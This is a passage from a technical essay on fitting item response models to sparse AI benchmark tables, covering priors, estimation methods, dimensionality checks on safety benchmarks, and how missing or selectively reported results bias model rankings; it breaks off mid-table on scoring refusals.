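Priors matter less when there are many models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 open-weight models to estimate the difficulties of 14,042 questions, then repeated the work on two random halves of 500 models. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. However, the 1,000 models came from only 50 combinations of base family and size, and random halves share most of those families, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the difficulties would hold for a new family.

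### A split-half test on safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had few responses to each item in their study of 192 models. They collected one response to each item from each available model, at a temperature of zero (the setting that minimises randomness) and with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and scored it with the benchmark's prescribed grader. They began with 5,255 items and removed 188 that had no answers or the same score for every model.

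| Benchmark | What it tests | Items kept |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | 520 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | 438 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | 802 |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | 676 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | 1,318 |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | 200 |
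| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 817 |

They fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark before looking for factors common to all eight. Each benchmark has its own scale, so a position of 1 on HarmBench does not mean the same as a position of 1 on AdvBench. To keep the estimates stable, they used a log-normal prior on discrimination (a bell curve for its logarithm) and a bell-curve prior on the item's intercept, −ab.

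To test the priors, they randomly split the models in half ten times and fitted the 2PL to each half. For each split, they took the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second. Without priors, an average of 28% remained on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, the averages were 68% and 76%.

An AdvBench item with an apparent discrimination of 10 would thus typically have come out near 3 when other models took the test, so most of its apparent discrimination was luck. Even with priors, the items that looked best lost between a quarter and a third of their discrimination, which matters because the study's short adaptive tests favour such items. Each half had only about 96 models, though, so estimates from the full set should be somewhat more reliable.

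Part of the improvement is mechanical, because a prior shrinks the inflated estimates in the first half, so they drop less in the second. A prior strong enough to set every discrimination to 1 would score 100% on this test, but the estimates would contain no information about the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their priors left most of the parameter distribution unchanged, which is somewhat reassuring. A better way to choose a prior's strength is to hide some responses and see which version of the model predicts them best.

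### More items help positions, more models help items

Adding items to a test gives each model more responses, so the estimate of its position becomes more precise. It does little to improve the estimates for existing items, because no new model has answered them. Adding models improves those item estimates but does little for the positions of existing models.

Qu and colleagues showed this in simulations where they knew the true values. With 1,000 models, increasing the number of items from 200 to 5,000 improved the estimates of the models' positions but generally did little for those of the item parameters. They then kept the number of items at 1,000 and increased the number of models over the same range, which improved the item parameter estimates but left the accuracy of the positions about the same.

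We can estimate how precise a difficulty can be. Under the Rasch model, a response carries information of P(1 − P), which is at most 0.25. If the average is 0.2 and the positions are known, the standard error of a difficulty is about 1/√(0.2N) for N models:

| Models that answered the item | 12 | 72 | 192 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of its difficulty | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

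Errors of 0.26 in the individual item difficulties are tolerable when estimating the ability of a model that answered a thousand items, since many of the errors cancel out. They can distort the estimate more for a model that answered only 30.

Running the same models again is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Takayama and Shimizu point out that repeated queries can reduce the noise in a model's responses but don't create independent respondents. If twelve models each attempt an item ten times, there are 120 responses but still only twelve models. An item that happens to suit three of them will look easy however many times they attempt it.

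Response probabilities give more detail than right-or-wrong responses. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) simulated 100 questions and reported that, under the Rasch model, probabilities from two models produced near-perfect estimates. Comparable accuracy from right-or-wrong responses required at least 64 models. Under the 2PL, right-or-wrong responses approached the accuracy of probabilities only at 128 models.

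The figure of 64 looks optimistic. The study reports an error below 0.05 when difficulties are estimated from probabilities, but 64 right-or-wrong responses normally leave an error of at least about 0.25. The result for two models also depends on simulated data that follow the formula. With real models, the probability of the correct option under one prompt may differ from the chance that the model reaches that answer after reasoning, and many developers don't release the probabilities.

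### Compare the estimation methods

The simplest method is joint maximum likelihood, which treats every position and item parameter as an unknown and estimates them together. With few models, it exaggerates the gaps between them. In the small table of two separate blocks, A solved two of three items and B solved the other, and joint estimation put A 1.39 units above B. Under the Rasch model, when exactly one of two models solves an item, the odds that it was A are exp(θA − θB). Here the odds were 2 to 1, so the gap should be 0.69, half the joint estimate. The estimate would still be double if A solved 200 of 300 items and B solved the other 100, because each extra item adds another difficulty to estimate from only two responses.

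With N models and many items, the exaggeration is a factor of roughly N/(N − 1), or 9% for 12 models and 0.5% for 192. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* avoids joint estimation because of a similar problem in the opposite case, where errors in the item estimates never disappear on a fixed-length test, however many models take it.

**Marginal maximum likelihood** assumes that the models' positions follow a distribution, usually a bell curve, and averages over it. For each model, the program weights a range of possible positions by how well they explain its responses. It refits the items with those weights and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing, then estimates the positions. The program therefore doesn't have to estimate positions and items together, but each item's estimates still depend on the few responses to that item. A bell curve may also suit a large sample of pupils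 better than a leaderboard with one cluster of small models and another of frontier models.

The R package mirt uses this method. Qu and colleagues ran it on six benchmarks with results for 2,211 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. It worked on the two with 541 and 756 items but failed to converge on the four with 1,192 to 12,032 items. In simulations with 1,000 models, it failed at 2,000 and 5,000 items, and it failed again when they deleted wrong answers from some columns. Near-constant columns or nearly identical pairs of columns can cause such failures.

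These results don't rule out marginal maximum likelihood for large tests. Qu and colleagues describe a prior on positions but only starting values for the item parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the same general method with priors on the item parameters and fitted as many as 1,318 items at once.

**Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC)** draws thousands of plausible sets of model positions and item parameters, with better-fitting sets appearing more often. It is slow, but the spread of the draws shows the uncertainty in any quantity calculated from them, such as the gap between two models.

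In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used MCMC to fit Rasch models with only a few AI models answering each item. For benchmarks other than agent tasks, they chose 12 AI models from across the ability range, including some from both extremes, and ran each up to 32 times per item. They checked the response matrix in four ways before the fit. Afterwards they checked that separate chains agreed, that there were enough effectively independent draws, and that the sampler had no numerical problems. All 25 benchmarks passed. Sun and colleagues also left out AI models one at a time and concluded that 12 were enough for stable difficulties. This supports the difficulties for AI models like those 12, but convergence doesn't show that the Rasch formula is right for the data.

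**Variational inference** fits a simpler distribution, often a separate bell curve for each parameter, to the full distribution of plausible values. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) found it orders of magnitude faster than MCMC at the same accuracy. But Qu and colleagues found in simulations that py-irt, a Python library that uses this approach, estimated both discrimination and easiness much less accurately than the other programs. They kept its default settings except for the limit on training rounds, and they left it out of their tests on real benchmarks.

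Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, had a similar experience with about 100 models. They kept py-irt for the Rasch model, where it agreed closely with a second method, but replaced it for the 2PL and 3PL because its prior overwhelmed the data. The problem may lie in the settings rather than in variational inference itself, since *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* also used variational inference, in different software, and obtained stable difficulties from 1,000 models. Anyone using py-irt to estimate discriminations, as *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* did when fitting a 2PL, should still check them with another program.

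**Neural estimators** train networks to produce the positions and item parameters. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) introduced PSN-IRT, which uses a pair of networks and the four-parameter formula. PSN-IRT gives single estimates without a reliable measure of uncertainty, so *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds an approximate one after training. The uncertainty measure is especially important for items with few contrasting responses, because the network outputs four parameters even for those.

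**Constrained matrix factorisation**, the method Qu and colleagues propose, is much faster. It treats the values of a(θ − b) as a table and improves them in repeated steps:

1. For each filled cell, calculate the current chance P and set a target equal to the current value of a(θ − b) plus 4 × (response − P).
2. Find the discriminations, none below zero, that bring the table closest to its targets. Do the same for the intercepts and then the positions.
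3. Repeat until the likelihood stops improving.

For example, a cell with P = 30% has a current value of −0.85. If the response was 1, its target is 1.95, so the next step raises the prediction. An empty cell's target is its current value, so the cell itself does not raise or lower the prediction.

On the six leaderboard benchmarks, this method was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative, and in simulations it was about as accurate as the better programs, or more accurate. But it does not yet provide error bounds, the simulations used at least 200 models, and the speed is of little help to an evaluator with 30 models.

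*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural estimator in 18,000 simulated conditions. The simulations used item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks and generated responses from three item response models. Classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while scalable ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve. For a table with fewer than a hundred models and about a thousand items, marginal maximum likelihood with priors or MCMC is usually the safer starting point.

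### Choose a model that the columns can support

The case for the Rasch model is strongest when few models have answered each item. It has one parameter per item, chance splits between right and wrong answers don't determine which items count most, and anyone can see how a response affects the result. In the study with 15 models, the Rasch fit converged and the 2PL did not. The Rasch fit also preserved the models' original ranking, but it always does so when the table is complete, so this isn't independent evidence in its favour.

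The item response model that best fits the existing responses may still rank new AI models less accurately. Dhar and colleagues found that the 3PL fitted best within most of their datasets and the Rasch model worst. They then used each one to select half the items and tested how well scores on that half reproduced the ranking, on all the items, of AI models left out of the selection. On translated MMLU questions, the median correlation was 1.00 for the Rasch model, 0.83 for the 2PL and 0.69 for the 3PL. On translated mathematics problems, it was at least 0.95 for all three. Discriminations also changed much more between languages than difficulties did, though they were stable within each language, so an item's discrimination may not carry over to a new setting.

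The Rasch model can also give misleading positions, particularly when coverage is unbalanced. Suppose two models have a position of 1, and all the items have difficulty 0. One model takes items with discrimination a = 2 and scores 88%, while the other takes items with a = 0.5 and scores 62%. If we assume that every discrimination is 1, these scores put the models at 2 and 0.5, which are 1.5 units apart. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the assumption of equal discriminations on all eight of their benchmarks. Discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten within each benchmark.

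The analyst can compromise between the Rasch model and the 2PL by using the 2PL with a prior that pulls discriminations towards a common value. A tight prior makes it behave almost like the Rasch model, while a loose one lets discriminations differ for items with enough data. When models took different benchmarks, the analyst can also give each benchmark its own typical discrimination, as long as enough models answered items from more than one benchmark to link them.

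The working rule below uses the simulated thresholds of about 64 and 128 models and the common advice, cited in the 15-model study, to have at least 200 respondents for a 2PL. The counts should include only distinct models and should be taken from the items with the fewest responses among those that matter for the comparison. Near-copies add little information, and discrimination is still hard to estimate for an item that only three of 200 models solved.

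| Models per item | Starting point | When to choose something richer |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 60 | Rasch, with priors | A 2PL with a tight prior, if the Rasch model predicts hidden responses clearly worse |
| About 60 to 200 | Rasch and a 2PL with priors, side by side | The 2PL, if it predicts hidden responses better and its discriminations survive a split of the models |
| More than about 200 | 2PL, with priors | The 3PL for multiple-choice items, if it predicts hidden responses better |

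The guessing floor, c, is hard to estimate because only weak models' answers to hard items provide information about it. When few models have answered each item, it is better to fix c at one over the number of options than to estimate it for each item. Adding a floor improved the fit on only one of the eight safety benchmarks according to AIC, which penalises extra parameters, and on none according to the stricter BIC.

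LiveCodeBench belongs in the first row, even though it has 72 models. No model lacks results for more than 342 problems, so the benchmark's roughly 8,500 empty cells must come from at least 25 models. That leaves at most 47 models with results for the newest problems. A Rasch fit with priors is the sensible starting point. Fitting a cautious 2PL as well would show whether any comparison between old and new models depends on choosing Rasch over 2PL.

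## Check that one scale fits models that took different items

The item response models described so far give each AI model a single position, θ, which assumes that all the items draw on one trait. If the items draw on two traits, θ blends them. The blend is the same for every AI model when all of them have answered the same items, but in an unbalanced table it differs from one AI model to another, so the ranking compares them on different blends of the two traits.

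Suppose a test has mathematics and coding items, all known to have difficulty 0. Models A and B have equal and opposite strengths, and each takes mostly items in its strong subject. Model C is moderately good at both.

| | Mathematics position | Coding position | Items answered (mathematics, coding) | Expected average | Fitted θ | Expected average on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +2 | −2 | 80, 20 | 73% | 0.99 | 50% |
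| Model B | −2 | +2 | 20, 80 | 73% | 0.99 | 50% |
| Model C | +0.5 | +0.5 | 50, 50 | 62% | 0.50 | 62% |

A and B tie for first place, although each would fail 88% of the items in its weak subject and C would beat both on an even mix of subjects. Adjusting for difficulty doesn't help, because all the items are equally difficult.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked whether their eight safety benchmarks measure one thing. They ran a factor analysis on the models' positions on each benchmark to find a few hidden dimensions that can reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

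| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end, OR-Bench-Hard at the other |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

OR-Bench-Hard loads in the opposite direction because its scoring is reversed, which doesn't by itself require a second scale. Reversing its scores raises the average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from −0.18 to 0.78. Reversing scores would not put truthfulness on the same scale, because its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.01. If one laboratory ran its models mainly on HarmBench and another mainly on TruthfulQA, a common θ would compare the strictness of one group with the truthfulness of the other.

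The number of factors is less certain. Some criteria favour three and others favour two. The BIC favoured two when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the individual responses directly. They consider it a robust conclusion that there are at least two. Contextual harm looks like the least well supported of the three, since it rests on two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.58. Those are also the only benchmarks in the set graded by string matching, which checks a response for fixed phrases, so the factor may partly reflect how models word their refusals.

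The factor analysis used only 134 of the 192 models. It excluded the 35 with grader failures and another 23, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, that lacked a whole benchmark. This could matter if, for example, graders failed more often on explicit answers to harmful requests. The excluded models would then tend to be less strict, and the narrower range of strictness among the remaining models would weaken its correlations with other traits. In the extreme case where the 58 excluded models were the least strict and both traits followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.65 (the study's estimate for refusal strictness and contextual harm) would shrink to about 0.51, making the two traits look more separate than they are. A correlation of zero would stay at zero, so the exclusions are less likely to explain the separation between strictness and truthfulness, unless they depended on both traits.

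Adding back the 35 models would be an easy check. An item response model can estimate their positions on every benchmark from the items that the graders did score, and the factor analysis requires only those positions.

### Items that favour particular models

Sometimes an item is easier for one model than its position and the item's difficulty predict. Statisticians call this a model-by-item interaction, and it can occur within a single benchmark. The latent space item response model, or LSIRM, adds a term for it to the Rasch formula:

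P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b − d)))

Here d is the distance between the model and the item on a two-dimensional map, which the program estimates along with θ and b. If two models have the same θ, the one closer to an item on the map is more likely to get it right.

*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* fitted this to 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Items close together on the map often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". On Web of Lies, a task with 250 yes-or-no questions, a model called BgGPT got all 122 items right where the answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 where it was "No". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, had the opposite result on every item. Either model could rank first or last on a subset of the items, depending on which ones it received.

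The study then estimated how much such tendencies contributed to each model's score. Two models, a Phi-3 variant and a distilled DeepSeek model, differed by only 14 total correct answers. Removing the estimated contribution moved the Phi-3 variant from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places.

These two models also disagreed on 2,158 items, or 37% of the test. That number alone is weak evidence against a single scale, because two models that answered independently, each with a 56% chance of getting any item right, would disagree on about 49%. The pattern of the disagreements is better evidence, as in Web of Lies.

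The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate, either. In a separate test with 17 models, the study scored the same questions by option label (A, B, C) and by option text. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, which fell to 0.88 after an adjustment for label effects. The map is more useful for finding items to inspect than for correcting the ranking.

### Dispositions with a best range

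A more basic doubt for dispositions is whether the chance of a 1 should rise steadily along the scale at all. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that too much of a disposition can hurt performance as well as too little. One of their examples offers a choice of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500.

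Their formula therefore gives each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

P = A / [(1 + exp(−a(θ − l))) × (1 + exp(−a(u − θ)))]

The chance of success is high between the limits and falls outside them. The constant A makes it 100% at the midpoint, and adjusting a for narrow bands keeps it close to 50% at each limit. If u is infinite, so that no amount of the disposition is too much, the formula becomes the 2PL.

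GPT-4.1 sets the limits by using a written rubric to assign each item levels from −3 to +3. This avoids calibration, so an evaluator can in principle place two models on the same scale even if they share no items. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method by using system prompts to push twelve models towards seven levels of four dispositions. The requested and estimated levels correlated at 0.9 or higher in 37 of the 48 model–disposition pairs, but for only four of the twelve models on introversion. Low correlations are hard to interpret because the model may not have followed the prompt or the scale may have measured it badly.

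The scale also depends on how accurate the limits are. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 dispositions, using items that GPT-4o wrote to have particular ranges. GPT-5.1 then judged the ranges without seeing the intended ones. It matched both limits on 30.5% of the items and came within one level of both on 83.2%. Random errors of one level would largely cancel out over many items, but a consistent error would shift the scores of every model that took those items.

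Every range in this set includes 0 and extends to one end of the scale, half to each end. A model at 0 should therefore pass every item, while models at −3 and +3 should each pass half. A Rasch fit to the correct answers would place the models at −3 and +3 together, well below the model at 0.

Much of this trouble comes from scoring whether the response was right. If a 1 instead means that the model refused, whether the request was harmful or harmless, the chance of a 1 should rise with the model's readiness to refuse. The evaluator can then decide separately how much refusal is desirable. This scoring doesn't work for a middle option like the $30 bet, which neither a very cautious nor a very reckless model would choose. Such items need a band, or scores that put the three options in order.

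### Tests for a table with gaps

A complete table allows a factor analysis, but a sparse one needs other checks. One is to hide some responses and compare how well statistical models with one scale and with several predict them. In each of ten rounds, the LSIRM study hid about 10% of the responses given by 100 AI models. Its baseline already let each AI model's performance vary by task and by correct answer. Adding the map raised the typical probability assigned to the actual response from about 70% to 72%, and predictions improved in every round.

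Hiding cells at random mainly tests predictions on the kinds of items each model has already taken. If A had answered only mathematics and B only coding, a single position of +2 for each would predict the hidden responses as well as separate positions for mathematics and coding could. Hiding all of a model's answers in one subject is a harder test. If A had also answered 20 coding items and those answers were hidden, its mathematics answers would place it at +2 and predict a coding score of 88%, but its actual score would be about 12%. This test requires some models to have answered both subjects, and the result may not hold for models that didn't.

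Another check is to refit on subsets of the items. Hardy and colleagues did this for six possible structures on repeated samples of items from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They scored predictions of held-out responses by AUC, the chance that a correct response gets a higher predicted score than an incorrect one. A single scale had an AUC of 0.90. The bifactor model, which gives each AI model a general position plus a separate one for each benchmark, had 0.95. A more flexible version that let the benchmark positions correlate fitted the correlations between items slightly better but had an AUC of only 0.77, so a good fit to the responses already collected is poor evidence for a complicated structure. Flexible structures could also fit well after the researchers randomly shuffled items between benchmarks, which suggests that benchmark names only partly indicate the underlying traits.

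For a smaller table, an analyst can split the items by subject and estimate each model's position from each part. A random split won't reveal a second trait, because each half has roughly the same blend of subjects. With 15 answers in each part, the standard error of the difference between a model's two positions is about 0.8, so the analyst would often miss a real gap of one unit. The analyst can make better use of the data by comparing the spread of the gaps across all models with the spread expected by chance.

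Finally, the analyst can estimate item difficulties separately from two families of models and compare them, as with anchor items. An item whose two difficulties differ unusually favours one family, perhaps because that family's developer trained on similar material. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study has 36 models from Alibaba and 11 from Meta, which gives a standard error of about 0.8 for the difference on one item. An item would therefore have to be roughly 1.5 units harder for one family to stand out, and in a test of 1,000 items, about 50 would appear to differ that much by chance. This check would also miss an advantage that a family has on every shared item, because the advantage would raise the family's estimated abilities instead.

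### One scale, several or none

A single scale is easiest to justify when each model has few results. A model with 30 answers has a standard error of about 0.4 on one scale, but about 0.7 on each of three scales with ten answers each. A single scale is also easier to explain, and a ranking requires one number per model. Hardy and colleagues found a strong general factor in capability benchmarks that stayed stable as the items changed, so one scale can be a reasonable summary of broad ability.

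They still reject a purely one-dimensional account, and the choice matters most for the top rankings. When they ranked models by the general factor and adjusted for things like size and contributor, about 90% of the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%. It isn't clear how much of that change came from the factor structure and how much from the adjustments.

Several scales are better when the traits are only weakly related and the models took different mixes of items. In the example at the start of this section, the analyst could estimate mathematics and coding separately, then average the two with equal weights for every model. A and B would fall to 0, below C at 0.5. This removes the bias but makes A's overall position less precise, with a standard error of about 0.39 instead of 0.22, because half of the average depends on only 20 coding answers. The analyst also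 has to justify the choice of weights.

If hardly any models took both kinds of item, the data can't show whether the traits are correlated. Separate rankings for each kind are then better than an overall one. A model with no coding answers should be left out of the coding ranking, because any score there would come from its mathematics results and an untested assumption about how the two abilities are related.

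### Position and accuracy as targets

Even when one scale fits, θ and average accuracy are different quantities. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that evaluators should say which one they mean by capability. Two models with the same average can have different values of θ, because the 2PL gives items different weights, while an average treats them all as equally informative.

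Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks, using several phrasings of each question. Accuracy and scale position mostly ranked the models in the same order, but they differed more in comparisons between tasks. For example, one Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its position was higher on the word-category task because the items were harder.

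Jo and Wilson also consider the objection that benchmarks are practical tools for quick decisions, so a simple average is good enough. They accept this use but reply that an average still depends on assumptions about which differences matter, and that people often reuse the scores for broader claims. Another objection is that evaluations should aim to predict how models behave in real use. They answer that a clear account of capability can help explain those predictions but can't replace them.

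When the table is incomplete, an analyst who wants to report accuracy can define it as the average over a fixed list of items and estimate it by using θ to calculate the model's chance of success on each one. This gives readers a familiar percentage, but it still depends on the scale being right. For model A, the single-scale fit would predict 73% on an even mix of mathematics and coding, when its true expected score is 50%.

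## Find out why cells are empty and test what that could change

Item response models leave empty cells out of the likelihood, which works only if no response is missing because of what it would have been. A scale can fit every recorded response well and still misplace a model whose failures are missing. The analyst therefore has to find out why each cell is empty, usually from run logs or whoever did the testing, because the reason can seldom be inferred from the scores.

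### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify gaps by what the chance of a gap depends on. The classification goes back to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, and its standard form has three kinds:

| Kind of gap | What the chance of an empty cell depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing in the table | A server outage ends some runs at random |
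| Missing at random | Recorded data only | An evaluator runs newer problems only on newer models and records the release dates |
| Missing not at random | The unseen response too, even after allowing for the recorded data | A developer withholds the results on which its model did badly |

The term "missing at random" is confusing because the gaps can follow a strict rule. It means that, among cells with the same recorded data, a cell is equally likely to be empty whether the response would have been a 1 or a 0.

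Gaps are missing completely at random if every cell has the same chance of being empty. Van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains that the causes of the gaps are then unrelated to the data. *Block-Conditional Missing at Random Models for Missing Data* (2011) calls this a strong assumption except in some studies that plan their gaps in advance. If the evaluator's server fails for an hour, the lost responses are probably a fair sample of the rest. But if runs end because the model reaches a time limit, hard items will probably time out more often, and the runs that time out may be the ones that were going badly. Comparing time-out rates on easy and hard items is a quick first check.

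Stanford AIMS Lab describes the gaps in LiveCodeBench as "not missing-at-random", partly because newer models have more complete results and tend to be more capable. Under Rubin's definition, those gaps can still be missing at random if the edition a model took depended on its release date and not on how it would have done on the later problems, and if the analysis takes the date into account.

### When the analyst can ignore the reason

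Write x for the recorded responses, u for the unseen ones and r for the pattern of filled and empty cells. The probability of everything the analyst observes is

P(x, r) = Σ P(x, u) P(r | x, u)

where the sum runs over every possible set of unseen responses. If the gaps are missing at random, P(r | x, u) is the same for every u, so it can move outside the sum:

P(x, r) = P(r | x) × P(x)

The positions and item parameters appear only in P(x), the observed-cell likelihood from before. The other factor doesn't affect which positions fit best, so the analyst can drop it.

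Rubin's second condition is that the parameters of the process that creates the gaps are distinct from those of the responses. For example, knowing how often a server fails should not help us estimate the models' abilities. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) states both conditions for test items and calls the missing responses ignorable when both hold.

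Confidence intervals can require a stronger assumption about the empty cells, because 95% is how often such intervals should contain the true value if the whole exercise were repeated. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) distinguishes values that are missing at random in the table actually obtained from values that would be missing at random in every table that could have arisen. The second condition is stronger and suits inferences about repeated samples.

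Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, applied Rubin's ideas about missing data to alternate test forms, targeted tests, adaptive tests, time limits, omitted answers and examinees' choice of tasks. Each has a counterpart in AI evaluation. Giving each model a random subset of items is like using alternate forms, and running newer problems on newer models is like targeted testing. A developer that chooses which benchmarks to report is like an examinee who chooses which questions to answer. This case is the most worrying because the developer may already know the results.

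Targeted testing can bias estimates even when all results are reported. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn, in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, distinguish internal selection, which uses earlier answers on the same test, from external selection, which uses other information, such as an examinee's education level. Internal selection, including adaptive testing, causes no bias if the analysis includes the answers used to select items. With external selection, marginal maximum likelihood must allow each group its own ability distribution to avoid bias.

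Suppose the newer models average 1 on the scale and the older ones average −1, but the analyst assumes a single bell curve for all of them, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A newer model that solves five of ten items with difficulty 1 should be at 1. The shared curve lowers its most probable position to 0.71, whereas a curve centred on the newer group would leave it at 1. The error shrinks as the model answers more items.

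Methods that estimate every position directly don't assume such a curve. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) proves its results for completely random gaps, but suggests it may be more reasonable to let the chance of a recorded response depend on the examinee's position and the item's parameters. It calls this "missing at random", although positions are not recorded data.

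### Gaps that follow difficulty

Apart from the grid of 150 conditions described earlier, Kang simulated four evaluations, with difficulties and gaps meant to resemble real ones. Kang ran each simulation 20 times and compared the estimated orders with the true one:

| Simulated evaluation | Coverage | Gap between easiest and hardest item | Rank correlation, averages | Rank correlation, 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
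| Language models on GLUE, a set of language tasks | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drugs in different hospitals | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving systems | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Cybersecurity products | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

The averages did worst for the cybersecurity products, even though that table had the smallest share of empty cells among the three incomplete tables. Its items varied most in difficulty, and the products were tested on very different mixes of easy and hard ones. One weak product was tested only on port scans, denial-of-service attacks and basic phishing, while the strongest was tested mainly on ransomware, previously unknown exploits and attacks by states. Averaging moved the third-best product up to first place and the second-best down to fifth.

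In the grid's conditions with at least 40% of the cells empty, the averages' correlation fell short of 1 by a mean of 0.118 when the gaps depended on difficulty, and by about half as much, 0.057, when the gaps were random.

Like the grid, the four evaluations favour the 2PL because their responses were generated from it. The simulations also had only 8 to 12 systems, with 100 to 1,000 trials in every filled cell. With 500 trials, the standard error of a cell's success rate is at most 2.2 percentage points, whereas many AI benchmarks record one response per cell. Most importantly, the gaps depended on item difficulty and system strength, never on whether a particular trial succeeded. Kang warns that data missing not at random could still bias the 2PL. The results are good evidence for adjusting for difficulty, but they don't show that the adjustment works when reporting is selective.

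Qu and colleagues ran larger simulations, with 1,000 models and 1,000 items. They first deleted up to 80% of the responses completely at random. Every method became less accurate as more responses were missing, but all except py-irt remained about equally accurate. They then made gaps more likely towards the bottom right of the table. With half the cells empty, the chance of a gap would rise from 27% in the top left corner to 73% in the bottom right. The methods again performed similarly.

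Qu and colleagues call this second pattern missing at random and intend it to represent models that fail on particular kinds of item. However, they drew abilities and difficulties without regard to row or column, so a model's number of gaps was unrelated to its ability. The simulation therefore tests uneven coverage. A table in which strong models are given the hard items would be a tougher test.

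### Gaps that follow the answer

Hiding failures raises a model's estimated position by an amount that we can calculate. Suppose that a share h₁ of a model's 1s and a share h₀ of its 0s are missing. The odds of a 1 among the recorded responses are then the true odds multiplied by (1 − h₁)/(1 − h₀). Under the Rasch model, this raises the position by

ln[(1 − h₁) / (1 − h₀)]

if the item difficulties are known. For a model that would solve half of the items, hiding only failures has these effects:

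| Share of failures hidden | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent success rate | 56% | 62% | 71% | 83% |
| Error in position | +0.22 | +0.51 | +0.92 | +1.61 |

The error is the same on easy and hard items, so the recorded responses look just like those of a better AI model. Checking how well the Rasch model fits them would not reveal the error.

Pohl and Becker (2020), in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, simulated this with 3,000 test-takers and 32 items. They removed 60% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, which left 30% of the cells empty. Fitting the Rasch model to the remaining answers overestimated average ability by 0.96 units, close to the 0.92 that the formula predicts.

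A simulation by Qu and colleagues seems more reassuring at first. They hid every model's wrong answers in some randomly chosen columns, and their matrix factorisation method still recovered the order of the models well.

The ranks could remain intact because the affected columns held only correct answers. If an item's difficulty can vary, the program can lower it until every model has nearly a 100% chance of success. The logarithm of that chance is close to 0 for strong and weak models alike, so the column has almost no effect on the estimates of the models' positions. The other columns are still complete, and because Qu and colleagues chose the affected columns at random, the result is much like giving every model a shorter test.

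Applying the rule to all the models also helped protect their order. Suppose every item's difficulty is fixed at 0 and half of the columns lose their wrong answers. Each model then loses about half of its failures, so its position rises by about 0.69. The order stays the same, but all of these models would look too good beside one with complete results.

Neither protection exists when one developer hides its own model's failures. The other models' wrong answers are still in the table and keep the estimated difficulties where they were, so almost all of the error is in that model's estimated position. Suppose there are 100 items with difficulty 0, a model at 0 that solves 50 of them and a rival at 0.5 that solves 62. If the first model's developer removes 30 of the 50 failures, its model has 50 right out of 70 and an estimated position of 0.92, well ahead of the rival. Testing more models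 makes the difficulty estimates more precise but doesn't correct this error.

Developers are more likely to leave out a whole benchmark than single items, and this causes the same problem. Suppose a model's results on six benchmarks, each converted to a position on the common scale, vary around its overall position with a standard deviation of 0.5. Reporting only the best three would raise the average by about 0.35. An evaluator can reduce this risk by asking for the list of benchmarks before the runs begin.

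### Refusals and invalid outputs

A model that refuses to answer, or whose output the grader can't read, leaves the analyst with a choice. The response may be missing data, a failure or the behaviour that the test is meant to measure. Take a mathematics test of 100 questions on which a model gets 60 right and 25 wrong, refuses 10 and gives 5 unreadable answers:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
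| Leave out refusals and unreadable answers | 60 / 85 | 71% correct |
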